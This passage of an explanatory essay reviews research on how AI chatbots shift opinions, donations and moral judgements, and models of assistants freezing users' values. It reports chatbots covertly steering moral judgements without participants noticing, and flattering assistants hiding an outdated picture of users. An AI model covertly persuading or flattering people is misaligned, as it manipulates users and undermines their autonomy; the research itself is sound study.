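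In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Here the AI changed what people did as well as what they said. But someone who gives more after learning what a small donation can achieve may already have cared about children.

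Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

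A shift of 1.9 points after a single short conversation could still decide a close vote. People may also talk to the same AI every day for years, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people become harder to persuade once they have heard the arguments. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger, and many other people would end the conversation.

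### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)* comes closer to measuring values. In the experiment, 53 people judged a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a chatbot without that aim.

The first chatbot made people's judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the second had no effect. The shifts were between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Participants did not notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

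The effect grew, which is surprising given how much the effects on policy opinions faded. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how long the researchers waited, and 53 people is a small sample, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The title may also overstate the result by using the word "values". A woman who judges a lie to a dying patient more leniently after a conversation might value honesty less than before, or she might value it just as much and have noticed how frightened the patient was. The chatbot did not change people's views about punishment, which suggests that its influence did not spread to all their moral views. Even so, its influence was hidden and could work in either direction, and both are signs of manipulation.

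### How a helpful AI could hold people back

An AI might also keep people's values from changing, without anyone intending it to. Imagine a personal assistant that has learned over several years that its user, Nora, cares most about her career. It finds her job openings, recommends books about leadership and fills her evenings with work. Then Nora has a child and begins to care more about her family. If the assistant keeps planning her life around her career, it may slow or even stop this change.

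Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this process. It represents values as positions in a space, and each person has an AI assistant. Three quantities matter most:

- *V*, the values the user holds now
- *M*, the AI's picture of the user's values
- *E*, the values that best fit the user's circumstances

At each step, the AI moves its picture some of the way towards the user's present values:

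*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*).

The learning rate λ is how quickly it does this. If λ is 0, the picture never changes, and if λ is 1, the AI adopts the user's latest values at every step. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random variation, which the full model includes, the user's values change as follows:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + α[*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)] + *w*[*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)].

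The α term pulls users towards the AI's picture of them, and the *w* term represents what users learn from experience. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equation it measures how strongly the AI influences the user.

A simplified version of Nora's case shows how the two pulls interact. The numbers here are an illustration worked out from the equations, and they do not appear in the paper. Let 0 stand for putting her career first and 1 for putting her family first. Nora and the AI's picture of her both start at 0, and when her child is born, the fitting value moves to 1. Let α be 0.3 and *w* be 0.1. If the AI never updates its picture, Nora stops changing when the two pulls are equal:

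0.3*V* = 0.1(1 − *V*),

which gives *V* = 0.25. She ends up only a quarter of the way to the values that fit her new life, and she stays there for as long as the AI keeps its old picture.

If the AI does update its picture of Nora as she changes, its pull on her disappears once the picture matches her. Her own experience then keeps moving her until she reaches 1, but she may take much longer to get there than she would have without the AI.

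| AI's influence and learning rate | Where Nora ends up | Steps until she is within 0.1 of the fitting value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 1 | 22 |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 37 |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.1 | 1 | About 100 |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0 | 0.25 | She never gets there |

If circumstances keep changing, an AI that updates its picture can still leave people behind permanently. Tomašev and colleagues show that when the fitting value moves by *v* at every step, the user ends up trailing it by

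*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

If *v* is 0.01, Nora would trail by 0.1 without the AI. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, she would trail by 0.4.

The effect can also spread from individuals to institutions. In one version of the model, laws and customs partly follow what people already value, so people who change slowly also slow down their society. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. Adding an AI with the same α and λ reduces that fraction from one half to one fifth.

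### What the simulations found

The researchers simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and gave each person's values 60 dimensions instead of one. When circumstances changed steadily, people with more influential assistants ended up with values that fitted their circumstances less well. These people also took longer to recover after a sudden change. Recovery times rose sharply when the assistant had a lot of influence (α above 0.25) and an outdated picture of the person (λ below 0.1). In a test with an extreme change, people whose assistants had little influence recovered quickly, but those with highly influential assistants were still far from the fitting values when the simulation ended.

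These people also kept using their assistants. In the model, people stop relying on an AI when its picture of their values no longer matches those values, but they don't check whether either fits the world. If the AI has held someone's values back, its picture still matches them, so the person sees no reason to complain. The researchers call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse, since a flattering AI can hide that its picture is out of date.

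The version of the model closest to an AI with fixed values adds a set of values chosen by the AI's developers. These values pull everyone in the same direction, which makes communities more alike even when they have little influence on one another.

All these results depend on the assumption that some values fit people's circumstances best and that people do better the closer they come to those values, so anything that slows their movement towards them counts as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, because circumstances can also push people towards worse values. For example, if a society is losing its protections for human rights, an AI that held people to their earlier values might do some good.

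Suppose the Dark Lords, instead of editing people's brains, had built a society in which only people who loved murder could succeed. Loving murder would then be the fitting value, and under the model, an assistant that helped people go on hating murder would be a failure. The same problem affects the researchers' proposed remedy, in which the AI reduces its influence whenever a person is far from the fitting values. To do this, the AI would need to know, or at least estimate, which values fit.

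The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants behave alike, and that nobody is born or dies. The last assumption leaves out the easiest way for values to change, which is for a new generation to grow up with different ones. The model contains no measurements of real people, so it can show how an AI might freeze values but not whether any AI is doing so.

### Are people's conversations becoming less varied?

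In that model everyone has their own assistant, but today hundreds of millions of people use the same few chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could create a loop. Developers train a chatbot on what people say, the chatbot repeats popular views to its users, and the users become more confident in those views. Developers then train the next version on what these users say.

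The loop is harmful because it leads people to count the same opinions twice. Suppose Sam tells a chatbot that he thinks population decline is good for young people. The chatbot learns from him and many others like him, and later tells him the same thing. Sam takes this as independent support for his view, although it partly reflects his own opinion. He becomes more confident, and the chatbot learns from his increased confidence.

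Qiu and colleagues modelled this with a group of people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, this happens whenever both kinds of trust are above 0.1. The researchers add that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, so the condition is not automatically met when millions of people use the same chatbot. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge would also work against the loop. The model concerns questions that have a true answer, so it applies to values only if there is some fact about which values are right, or some other standard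 by which a group could be mistaken.

They also simulated the loop with 100 software agents, all run by a small language model and given starting opinions from an online debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had formed its own view by reading theirs. On all four topics tested, the agents' opinions converged, usually near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and people might not change their opinions as easily.

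Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They picked out the ideas related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied these were. The variety fell over time among people using GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5.

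The evidence from the releases of new versions is somewhat stronger. If the loop exists, a version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of variety. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downward all three times the website switched to a new version. They then followed the most active 1% of users and tried to rule out other explanations, such as changes in who was using the site. All six of their measures again pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

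Qiu and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data also measure what people talked about, which may have little to do with what they valued. If a devout Catholic and a committed feminist both start asking a chatbot about abortion, the range of topics shrinks, but the two may disagree as strongly as ever. A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots for a long time and ask them directly about their values. The researchers point out that AI companies are best placed to run such a test.

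### Telling a change of values from noise

One way to avoid freezing people's values is to update the AI's picture of them more often. In Nora's case, a higher learning rate made a big difference. But the AI has to learn from what people say and do, and people are not very consistent.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how inconsistent people's moral choices are. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up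 to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were evenly balanced. Some people gradually simplified their decisions by relying more on whichever factor mattered most to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor.

It is hard to say which of these changes an AI should follow. People who simplify their decisions may have worked out what they care about, or they may just be tired of answering questions. Their choices alone can't show which is true, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. An AI that learned with λ at 0.5 would move halfway towards whatever a tired person said. With a much lower λ, it would mostly ignore such lapses, but it would also be slow to adapt to a real change in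 values.

The researchers also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, depending on the kind of model. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over time after training. The study lasted only days and concerned imaginary patients, so it can't show how much people's moral views change over a lifetime. But it shows that an AI could easily confuse ordinary inconsistency with moral change.

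### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, studied changes in values that take longer than a few weeks. They trained 18 language models on books, laws and newspapers written between 1221 and 2022, with two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model was meant to represent the people of its time. The researchers compared the models' values by giving them thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world.

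The researchers then set three tests for methods of training AI. In the first, the AI has to keep up with values as they change from one century to the next. In the second, it has to predict how values will change. In the third, the AI also influences the simulated people, and the researchers check whether those people move towards the values of later centuries.

Some methods retrained the AI on each century's values. Others projected past changes in values forward. Projecting a straight line usually did worse than following the latest values, but a more complicated projection sometimes did better. The researchers call these results exploratory. The texts are nearly all in English, and the models reflected the historical trends in values only weakly.

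Another problem is that the second and third tests measure progress by how close values come to those of later centuries. If everyone had loved murder in the last century of the data, an AI would have scored well by predicting this and helping people get there. The tests measure whether an AI can anticipate how values changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change was an improvement.

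### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies shows an AI deliberately causing a lasting change in the things a whole population values for their own sake. To test this directly, researchers would have to try to change the deepest values of many people, compare them with similar people who had not talked to the AI, and follow both groups for years. No ethics committee is likely to approve this. Observing people who already use chatbots would be easier, but values also change over decades without AI, and the people who use chatbots most may have been different to begin with.

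The lack of such evidence is only weak reassurance about a superintelligent AI. The systems in the persuasion experiments usually had less than 15 minutes and could only send text. They did not know the participants well, control what else those people read, or raise their children. An AI that ran the world could do all three. But the experiments also give little support to the fear that an AI could permanently change someone in a single conversation. After a few months, most participants' opinions had returned to roughly where they would have been without the conversation.
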